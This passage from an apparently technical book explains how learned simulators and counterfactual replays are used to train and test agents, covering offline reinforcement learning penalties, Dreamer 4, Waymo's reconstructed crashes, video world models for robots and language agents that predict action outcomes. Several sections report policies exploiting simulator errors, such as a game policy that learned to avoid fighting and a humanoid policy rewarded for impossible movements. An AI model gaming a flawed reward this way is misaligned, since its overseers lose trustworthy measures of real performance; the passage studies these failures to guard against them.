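The lift's average predicted time is eight seconds shorter than the side corridor's. If the robot measures uncertainty by the standard deviation and sets λ = 1, it takes the side corridor, because the penalised time is 100 seconds for the side corridor and 110 for the lift. The penalty also makes the lift look slower than the main corridor, which takes 108 seconds on average. With any λ below 0.44, the robot would choose the lift. A cut-off like MOReL's with a threshold of 30 seconds would also reject it, because the fastest and slowest predictions for the lift are 60 seconds apart.

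Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble protects against model errors only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Five models trained on the same trips past an open fire door may all predict that the door is open when it is closed. Their disagreement is then close to zero, and so is the penalty. Hidden confounders cause the same problem, because every model in the ensemble learns the same misleading pattern.

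Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues also published in 2020, needs no simulator. An agent that learns action values from fixed records can exploit errors in those values just as it exploits errors in a simulator. In its simplest form, CQL adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α · (average Q of the actions the new policy takes − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average (Q − target)²

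The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If a table holds a separate value for every action, the values that minimise this sum are

Q(s, a) = target − α · (w − 1)

where w is the importance weight. Suppose the robot took the lift on 5 per cent of recorded trips and the side corridor on 25 per cent, and during training its policy has moved to 60 and 30 per cent. The weights are 60 / 5 = 12 and 30 / 25 = 1.2. With α equal to one second, CQL makes the lift look 11 seconds slower and the side corridor 0.2 seconds slower. If the targets are −90 and −98, the values become −101 and −98.2, and the policy turns back towards the side corridor.

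### Keeping the old policy unless the records support a change

A different group of methods takes the existing policy as the default. High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, splits the records in two. The agent uses one part to find a promising new policy π′ and the other to estimate its value by importance weighting. In one version, it switches only if

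V̂(π′) − 1.64 · SE ≥ V(π)

where V̂(π′) is the estimate, SE is its standard error and V(π) is the value of the old policy. If the estimate is unbiased and roughly normally distributed, a policy no better than the old one passes at most 5 per cent of the time.

That rule accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, which Romain Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, decides separately for each action in each state:

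if N(s, a) < N_min, then π′(a | s) = π(a | s)

N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in the records for state s. The agent keeps the old probability for each action with too few records and gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.

Suppose the robot's old policy uses the main corridor on 70 per cent of trips, the side corridor on 25 per cent and the lift on 5 per cent, and its 400 recorded trips include 280, 100 and 20 by these routes respectively. If the minimum is 50 records per route, the new policy still uses the lift on 5 per cent of trips and uses the side corridor on the other 95 per cent. After about 600 more trips, the robot will have enough records to judge the lift. If the old policy had never used the lift, the new one wouldn't either, and the robot would never collect those records.

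The 2020 papers on MOPO, MOReL and CQL tested their methods on fixed collections of recordings, mostly of simulated robots that walk and run. All three reported results at least as good as the best earlier methods on many tasks, and Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL's returns were often two to five times as high. In one MOPO test, recordings of a simulated animal learning to run were enough to train it to jump. A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty can therefore do more than copy its recordings, provided that the models' predictions still agree a little beyond them.

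### Dreamer 4

The best-known agents that train inside world models belong to the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Earlier versions kept collecting real experience while they trained, which could correct errors in the world model. *Physical AI* describes DayDreamer, which did this on physical robots so that the agent could learn from its latest policy's mistakes.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed that safeguard. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from 2,541 hours of recordings of human players. Finding diamonds takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers first trained a world model on the recordings, then trained a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise success. Finally, they improved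 the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the real game. An agent built on a large pretrained vision-language model and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Dreamer 4 also did better than its own imitation policy, by the widest margin on the hardest steps, so at least some of what it learned in the world model applied to the real game.

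Three features of the training limit exploitation. Every rollout starts from a recorded scene. The policy also pays a penalty for departing from the imitation policy π₀:

0.3 · Σ π(a | s) · log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, becomes large if the policy often takes actions that the players almost never took. Finally, the update uses only the sign of each advantage. The researchers chose this to balance different tasks, but it also means that a greatly inflated prediction affects the update no more than a slightly inflated one.

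Human testers could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, compared with 5 inside the best earlier one. But the new model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

### A collapse that no simulated score revealed

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) measured exploitation of simulator errors directly by testing a policy in the real game after every update. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. Kieto trained the policy only inside a learned simulator, with rollouts of 1,400 steps instead of the usual 15 to 20, and played it against the game's built-in program.

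An early version won about a third of its real games as Radiant. Further training made it worse. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the slower run's collapse, the simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other simulated measure had a much stronger one. Real kills and deaths fell along with real wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

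The simulator gave heroes too much experience for staying safe, and the reward penalized dying, so the policy learned to avoid fighting. In the real game, this led to long matches that the policy did not win.

In an ordinary accuracy test on games like those it had learned from, the simulator predicted the right number of tower falls. In games that the final policy played, it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred, and its predictions of heroes' health were less accurate than assuming no change.

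Kieto removed the penalty for dying and made two other changes. The simulator kept learning from the policy's newest real games, which reduced its error on tower falls to 16 per cent or less. A KL penalty also discouraged the policy from departing from an "anchor", the version that had done best in real games so far. The KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from Dreamer 4's, so the penalty grows when the policy abandons actions that the anchor still takes. A new version replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more games than the anchor out of 300 fresh games.

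With these changes, the policy won 70.2 per cent of 600 real games as radiant, and it never collapsed. When the training recipe was kept the same, updating the simulator raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). Kieto reported only games that had not been used to choose a policy. This mattered because the initial policy had won 45 per cent of the games used for selection but 34 per cent of the new ones.

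The result is more useful as a measurement than as evidence of skilled play, because the game's own program wins every match as radiant when it plays itself, and neither program ever won as dire. The policy's style of play also reflected the simulator's errors. The simulator reproduced only 17 per cent of real stuns, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the simulator. The policy stunned opponents before 7 per cent of its kills, compared with 26 per cent for the game's program, and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed.

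Work with robots suggests that training in a flawed simulator can still help, though less than training in a corrected one. In *GroundedDream* (2026), training in a video simulator raised a real robot's success rate by 8 percentage points before the researchers corrected the simulator's physics and by 20 points afterwards.

### When caution blocks real improvements

Every method that penalises uncertainty also rejects some good actions. If the lift really takes 80 seconds, the cautious robot loses 18 seconds on every trip and never finds out. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same dilemma for programs that filter simulated experience, since a strict threshold throws away useful experience and a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict. The loss from caution is greatest when the existing policy is bad, because the records then contain few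 examples of anything better.

Better estimates of uncertainty can ease the dilemma. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), an agent learns to estimate how reliable each simulated state is, and its estimated uncertainty falls as the model improves. Using these estimates to filter experience improved performance by up to 23 per cent in three simulated control tasks.

Another answer is to try the uncertain action a few times. Suppose the five predictions for the lift are equally likely to be right and the lift always takes the same time. The robot then needs only one trip to learn how long the lift takes. At worst, that trip takes 120 seconds, 22 more than the side corridor. In three of the five cases, the lift is faster by 38, 18 or 8 seconds, and the robot can use it from then on. Averaged over all five cases, the trial saves 12.8 seconds on every later trip. In medicine, even one trial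 of an uncertain treatment may be too dangerous.

Trials are most informative where the policy and the model are likely to disagree with reality. Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real one:

minimise over models M̂ the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where M is the real environment. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered to the policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

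A policy that exploits a learned simulator's errors can also be used to collect data for correcting them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grasp and lift a box, and its policy earned reward in the world model through physically impossible movements. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of what happened. The retrained model no longer showed the impossible movements.

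Continuing to train the model on real experience goes further, since the model can keep up as the policy changes, but it gives up much of the reduction in real experience that made a simulator attractive. Kieto's policy never trained directly on a real game, but the project still played about 46,000 real games, mostly to decide which version of the policy to keep.

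## Self-driving cars and robots, tested in reconstructed and generated scenes

To test a driverless car's software, developers rebuild recorded scenes in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with the software and simulate what would have happened. They do this because they can't test the car in thousands of real fatal crashes the way they can test a game-playing policy in thousands of real games.

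### Replaying a scene with a different driver

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, does this with its own test drives. When a test driver takes over from the software, the company wants to know whether the car would have crashed without help. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Give the simulated car the position, speed and acceleration that the real car had just before the driver took over, and give the software the recorded sensor data.
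2. Let the software drive on.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, simulate how the other road users would have reacted.

These predictions make up much of Waymo's early safety record. The company counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019 (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*).

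The fourth step is necessary because recorded road users cannot react to the simulated car. Suppose two cars are travelling 25 metres apart at 15 metres per second (34 mph). Neither brakes in the recording, but in the simulation the software brakes the front car at 3 m/s², which would stop it in five seconds. The gap shrinks by 1.5t² metres in t seconds, so the recorded car hits the simulated one after 4.1 seconds. A real driver would have braked too. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap once they have stopped is smaller by 15 metres for every second the driver behind took to react.

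| Car behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed replay of the recording | Collision at 27 mph |
| Driver brakes after 1 second | Stops 10 metres short |
| Driver brakes after 1.5 seconds | Stops 2.5 metres short |
| Driver brakes after 2 seconds | Collision at 12 mph |

Fixed replay treats other road users as part of the noise, although the car's actions influence them. This is a version of the isolation assumption in the Bing experiment, and it can hide a crash. If an oncoming driver braked in the recording to let the car turn left, she will brake again in the replay, even if the new software pulls out far more abruptly.

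Reactive agents, simulated road users that respond to the car, avoid both errors. But the answer then depends on how the agents behave, as the last three rows of the table show. Waymo uses a model of normal human behaviour, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes such modelling as an active area of research. These models can be badly wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated drivers with real ones just before a crash. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, while the agents in two earlier programs mostly kept accelerating. A car tested against those agents could fail tests in which a real driver would have helped prevent the crash.

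### Waymo's software in old fatal crashes

The largest published test of this kind to use real fatal crashes is also Waymo's. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers, all Waymo employees, then ran the company's software in its own simulator.

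The study excluded crashes with too little documentation, vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and places where the road no longer matched the map. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, one at a time. The initiator was the driver who made the first unexpected move, and a responder was a driver who had to react to it.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
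|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

If software that keeps to the speed limit replaces a human who was speeding, the car will reach the junction later and may miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore timed each simulation so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They started Waymo's car far enough away that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.

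The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks because the software avoided their crashes by following the rules of the road, whereas the human drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic. For drivers who had run a red light, the researchers worked out the timing as if the light were green, then turned it red for the test, so the car only had to stop. The result confirms that the software does not repeat these human errors, but Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that it may make other errors that do not appear in records of human crashes.

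As the responder, the software avoided 32 crashes, and in 20 of them it slowed or changed course early enough that it never had to brake hard or swerve. In the three crashes whose outcome didn't change, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Some assumptions made the test harder, such as that the other driver never reacted, although real drivers often brake before a crash. Others made it easier. The reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the car's view or its escape route, and the simulated sensors performed at their average level. The researchers used one reconstruction of each crash and varied only the traffic-light timings. They warn that the software avoided some crashes by small margins, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the result.

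### Comparison with an attentive human

Some of the drivers in these crashes were drunk, and others may have been distracted, so outperforming them is a low standard. In their 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues compared the software with a modelled driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON never looks away from the danger. A statistical model based on real crashes and near-crashes determines how soon it reacts. It then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

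The researchers left out the three rear-end crashes and the 20 that Waymo's software had avoided without an emergency manoeuvre. Of the remaining 16, the software avoided 12 and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. A difference of two crashes is small, but the software also had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because it reacted sooner.

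This comparison covers only the emergency, because NIEON takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's software has chosen. In one case, NIEON did slightly worse than the human driver in the actual crash. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) reports that the estimated chance that a skilled, attentive human could prevent a collision depends strongly on the driver model used.

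Waymo uses this comparison to decide whether new software is ready for release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a library of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, in which the software must meet criteria based on the modelled driver's results. One release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it slowed down where the earlier version would have passed. It still met the criteria, partly because the change also affected when the modelled driver began to react. A benchmark that uses the car's own approach can therefore shift when the software changes. In its 2020 account of its safety methods, Waymo rejects basing any decision entirely on simulation or entirely on driving.

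### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, having left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. The girl reported minor injuries.

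Five days later, Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo attributed the second figure to a peer-reviewed model, but did not name the model or show the calculation.

The claim is plausible, though limited. If the car and the human both brake the way NIEON does, the human would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake about a quarter of a second later, and a computer could easily react that much sooner.

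But a small difference in approach speed matters just as much. Suppose the human driver takes one second to start braking and the girl appears just under 10 metres ahead. If he is driving at 17 mph, he hits her at 14 mph. If he is driving at 15 mph, he hits her at about 7 mph, and at 12 mph he stops before reaching her.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He argues that models like NIEON measure how quickly a driver reacts once a child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have been more cautious. He calls a child stepping out between cars "a Friday at school dropoff". NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is examining the same issue in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation into whether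 the car used appropriate caution so close to a school.

Outsiders could check only part of Waymo's account. The NTSB had video from the car and a school security camera, and it confirmed the 17 mph speed and the braking. Its preliminary account did not include the speed at impact or an estimate for a human driver, and as of March 2026 the NTSB had not yet determined the cause. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Even with the video, outsiders would need to know the model's reaction time to reproduce the 14 mph figure.

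### Counting crashes instead of simulating them

Comparing crash rates across a fleet doesn't require estimating what a human would have done in a particular emergency. Waymo publishes the crash rates of its driverless cars alongside benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets. Waymo reports that its cars have lower rates than the human benchmarks for crashes that cause any injuries, cause serious injuries, or set off airbags.

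Comparing self-driving cars' crash rate with a human benchmark gives much stronger evidence of overall safety than a few dozen simulations. It includes the benefits of cautious driving as well as fast reactions, and it counts crashes that nobody thought to simulate. It still relies on a counterfactual, because the human crash rate has to represent what would have happened if people had driven those miles. If the human drivers faced more dangerous roads or times of day, that difference would be a hidden confounder. For example, suppose the cars had 50 injury crashes over a distance where the benchmark rate implies 100. If the benchmark came from roads twice as dangerous, the cars would be no safer than human drivers.

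Fleet statistics also cannot show whether the car in Santa Monica was going too fast. They describe software that has already been on the road, so they are not enough to justify approving the next version. Evidence about deaths accumulates slowly. The 2021 study cites estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles to show a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes.

### What a library of past scenes leaves out

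Suppose a driverless car on a freeway enters a stretch closed for construction and tries to get around the police cars holding back traffic. It hits nothing, but it endangers the construction workers.

The Chandler study could not have revealed a problem like this, because it excluded crashes on fast roads and crashes where construction had since changed the road too much for the map. Records of human crashes reflect the mistakes people make, and few people try to drive around a police roadblock into a building site. Waymo's larger library also draws on the company's own driving, so engineers can add a scene like this one, but only once they have seen or imagined it. This car would also pass a test that counts only collisions.

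Waymo's experience with school buses shows how hard it is to confirm a repair. In late 2025, the company updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. The update did not solve the problem, though it may still have had some effect, since the later period could have included more driving.

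### Robots in generated video

To test a robot in an ordinary physics simulator, engineers would have to model the shape, weight and flexibility of every household object it handles. A video world model instead learns from recordings to generate what the robot's cameras would show after each movement.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built at Google DeepMind by training the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The simulator starts from a real picture of the scene. The policy chooses the robot's movements, the model generates the next views from four cameras, and the policy responds to those views. A person then watches the eight-second video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

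The researchers used a simulator to predict how well eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot would perform on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the predictions with real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

The researchers then used an image editor to change the starting picture, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an extra soft toy on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for the failures. When told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, the robot reached for a banana instead. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

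The generated physics was least reliable when the robot touched objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

In other simulators, such errors often make a policy look better than it is. *ProWorld* (2026) describes videos in which the gripper misses an object and then lifts it anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect on success rates, using an ordinary physics simulator as the reference. The line that best fitted the older video models' predictions was

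predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would be predicted to succeed 91 per cent of the time, but one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would be predicted to succeed 18 per cent of the time. Further training on counterfactual examples reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

The people or programs that judge the videos can also make errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), an automatic judge sometimes reported success or near success when almost nothing in the scene had moved.

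### High correlations and missed failures

Later papers report closer agreement between simulators and real robots. The correlation with real success rates was 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), 0.95 for three policies in *ProWorld*, and 0.98 for six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026).

The last figure comes from an easier test. For each of 90 sessions per policy, the model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never responded to a generated image. This is the reverse of fixed replay on the road, because the robot's own behaviour is fixed. The test shows that the model can predict the results of given actions, but not how the policy would behave if an early error in the video changed its input.

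A simulator can also predict success rates accurately but get the causes of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in seven video world models with failures in a reference environment. In one set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often policies failed through bad planning or bad execution were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which each policy would fail. An engineer who relied on it might try to improve a robot's planning when the problem was its grip.

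The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In the same set of tasks, 95 per cent of the models' responses understated the change in success rate. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, which is meant to find the conditions where a policy stops working.

### Choosing policies and choosing actions

Choromanski and colleagues used their simulator to compare policies and look for dangerous behaviour, not to train policies or approve them for release. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A simulator can be useful for finding hazards even if its success rates are wrong, because researchers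 can confirm each hazard with a real test. A generated scene without an accident is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe.

Comparisons between policies are also less reliable when the policies are new. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model.

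A robot can also use a video model while it works to simulate several possible actions, then carry out the one with the best predicted result. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested this after training a model to better distinguish successful actions from failed ones. The model's predictions improved, but using it to choose actions did not produce a statistically clear increase in the robot's success rate.

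## Language agents that predict the result of an action before or after taking it

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads a description of the situation, such as a web page or an error message, and writes the next step, such as a click or a change to some code. Many agents work in a loop in which they propose several actions, predict the result of each, choose one and carry it out. The prediction can come from a language model or from a program that tries the action on a copy of the situation.

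### Imagining a click before making it

Web agents need predictions because they cannot undo some actions, such as submitting an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called WebDreamer that uses a language model at every stage.

1. The model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change.
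3. It judges whether the imagined result completes the task (1 point), is on the right track (0.5) or is wrong (0). The agent averages several such judgements.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

In their example, an agent looking for a disk on a shopping site considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. It imagines two steps for each option. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent does that. Three judgements of "complete" and two of "on the right track" would average 0.8.

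| Test | Tasks | Success, acting directly | Success, WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of websites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% |

WebDreamer completed 118 of the 437 tasks and the direct agent completed 88. Both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the difference between them is more informative today than the success rates. Most of the gain came from the predictions. When Gu and colleagues had the model score the proposed actions without predicting their results, it did only slightly better than the direct agent.

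An agent can also try each action for real and reset the website afterwards, but this works only on copied websites, because live ones can't be reset this way. The method succeeded on 26.2 per cent of the VisualWebArena tasks. A shopping task took 13 minutes, compared with three minutes for WebDreamer and one and a half for acting directly.

WebDreamer performed best when it imagined one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. On imagined pages, the model tended to propose useful-looking actions that the real page would not have offered, so every path began to look promising. WebDreamer also does not use pessimism, which would lower the scores of uncertain predictions, and the model that scores a prediction may accept the same false details as the model that wrote it.

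### Testing a correction before remembering it

WebDreamer uses each prediction once and then begins the next task with the same policy. Other agents, such as Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), try to keep what they learn. After a failed attempt, Reflexion has the model write a comment, which it reads before later attempts. The comment may say that a different action would have worked, but Reflexion stores it without testing that claim.

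Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, add the missing test. Suppose an agent has to find everyone in a database who is at least 18, and it writes a query with the condition "age > 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18. CounterMem then does the following:

1. **Propose.** It generates up to four small edits to the failed action, such as "age >= 18".
2. **Test.** It runs each edit from a copy of the original state. Depending on the task, the test is a set of software tests, a proof checker, a comparison of query results or a logic solver.
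3. **Compare.** Each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1. An edit qualifies if it beats the original action by more than 0.05 and does not repeat or contradict existing records.
4. **Store.** The record holds the situation, both actions, their results and the conditions for reuse. Here the condition is that the request includes the boundary value, as "at least" does. A request for people strictly above 18 does not meet it.

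On a later task, the language model drafts an action. CounterMem retrieves up to three records whose conditions fit, and a small separate network chooses one or none. The language model then uses any chosen record to revise its draft. The small network learned from 2,000 practice decisions, with a reward for completing tasks and penalties for tests, failed attempts and text processed.

CounterMem can run both queries on the same database, so it observes both outcomes and doesn't need to assume how the noise would have affected the other action. However, the comparison can only reveal a mistake if the data makes the two queries return different results. If nobody in the database is exactly 18, for example, both queries return the same people.

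Pu and colleagues added CounterMem to Reflexion and to ReAct, an agent that responds to feedback as it works but writes no reflections. They ran both agents on twelve sets of tasks in mathematics, programming, program verification, database queries and two kinds of logic problem. With the language model gpt-oss-120b, CounterMem raised both agents' scores on all twelve sets, by an average of 12.6 points out of 100. To find out what testing contributes, they removed parts of the method and measured the gain in four of the six fields.

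| Version | Gain for ReAct | Gain for Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Stores corrections without testing them | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Tests alternatives but stores nothing | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Tests and stores (CounterMem) | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Tests and stores, but offers records at the wrong decisions | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Testing a correction before storing it thus added 13.3 points for ReAct and 6.1 for Reflexion. The last row shows that a tested correction still does not help when applied in the wrong place. The researchers also tried tasks that resembled an earlier one but for which its correction was wrong, such as a request for people strictly above 18. Harmful uses of memory rose from 11.8 to 34.2 per cent when they deleted the conditions from the records.

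Some of the individual scores look unreliable. For instance, the ReAct agent's programming score fell from 48.7 to 38.1 when it was allowed to generate extra candidate answers, which is odd for a method that only adds options. One of the database tests sampled just 40 tasks, which gives a standard error of about eight points. Chance probably doesn't explain 24 improvements out of 24, but it could explain much of the variation in their size.

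The experiments do not show whether the trained network chooses records better than a simple fixed rule would. The method also needs an automatic test and a state the program can copy, so it suits code and databases better than live websites.

### What a different instruction would have led to

Sometimes the action is the user's instruction to an agent. An engineer disappointed by how an agent configured a mobile network may wonder whether a different instruction would have worked better. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) addresses this question with a structural causal model of the exchange. In the model, the instruction leads to the agent's action, the action leads to measurements from the network, and the agent uses all three to write a report.

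The program has to keep the noise fixed while it changes the instruction. This is easy with a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability and draws one at random. The researchers make it draw with the Gumbel-max method, and the program can save the random numbers and reuse them. The method was an untestable assumption when applied to sepsis patients, but here the program actually uses it to choose each word.

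The network's noise is harder to recover because nobody records it. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated examples to infer this noise from the agent's action and the measurements that followed. The program then replays the language model with the new instruction, runs a simulator of the network with the inferred noise, and writes the report the engineer would have received.

Farzaneh and colleagues tested this on a 5G base station. The instructions specified the number of devices, the traffic load, the length of the trial and the rule for sharing capacity. A detailed simulation stood in for the real network, so they could get the true answer by rerunning it with the same random seed and the new instruction. The agent's own simulator was a simplified version of it.

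| Method | Average error, data rate | Average error, delay | Report judged closest to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred noise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| New run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| New run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

Replaying the episode in a cruder simulator was more accurate than trying the new instruction on the "real" network, because random events differ in a new run. The new run would be more relevant to an engineer deciding what to do next.

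A single predicted report can still be wrong, so the researchers also generate sets of reports. The program repeatedly draws a possible value of the noise and writes a report for it. It adds the report to the set if the report's quality passes one threshold and its difference from those already in the set passes a second. It stops once the best report passes a third threshold. A set fails if none of its reports is close enough to the truth.

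To choose the thresholds, they used 150 cases with known answers. Suppose the engineer will accept failures in a share ε of cases, and N of the n sets fail under some choice of thresholds. The program calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly ε:

p = Σ C(n, k) · εᵏ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to N

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of n. With n = 150 and ε = 0.1, about 15 failures would be normal. Eight failures give p = 0.03 and nine give p = 0.06, so at the 5 per cent level a single choice of thresholds passes with at most eight. When the program tries many choices, it applies a stricter level, since one of them could pass by luck.

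The thresholds that pass keep the failure rate at or below ε, except with a small probability that the engineer sets in advance. In the experiment, the failure rate closely followed the chosen target. The guarantee applies to the average over cases like the 150, not to each answer. Calibration also requires true counterfactual outcomes, which the researchers had only because they simulated the network. An operator of a physical network could calibrate against a detailed simulation, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulation.

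### Changing the model instead of its notes

CounterMem stores what the agent learns in records and never changes the language model, so if someone deletes the records, the agent behaves exactly as it did before it had them. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to write each action, so the agent retains what it learned without finding and reading a record.

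Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train agents on the outcomes of their own alternative actions. They begin with demonstrations by an expert. At each step of a demonstration, the untrained agent proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry these out and record what happens. No reward is necessary. They use the results in two ways:

- **Predicting results.** The model learns to predict the next state after each action, and afterwards learns to imitate the expert. It makes no explicit predictions when it later acts.
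- **Explaining the choice.** The model sees the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation and the expert's action together. If a customer wants a shirt for at most $20, for example, the explanation might be that the red shirt matches the requested colour but costs $30.

The researchers tested three models on eight kinds of task, and both methods outperformed plain imitation every time. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B in WebShop (a simulated shop) and ALFWorld (a text game about household chores).

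| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation with explanations not based on results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Predicting results, then imitation | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Imitation with explanations based on results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

In the second row, the model was trained on its own explanations of why the expert's action was right. As with an untested reflection, the model wrote these explanations without seeing what the alternatives led to, and it performed worse than when it was trained without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations contained invented facts.

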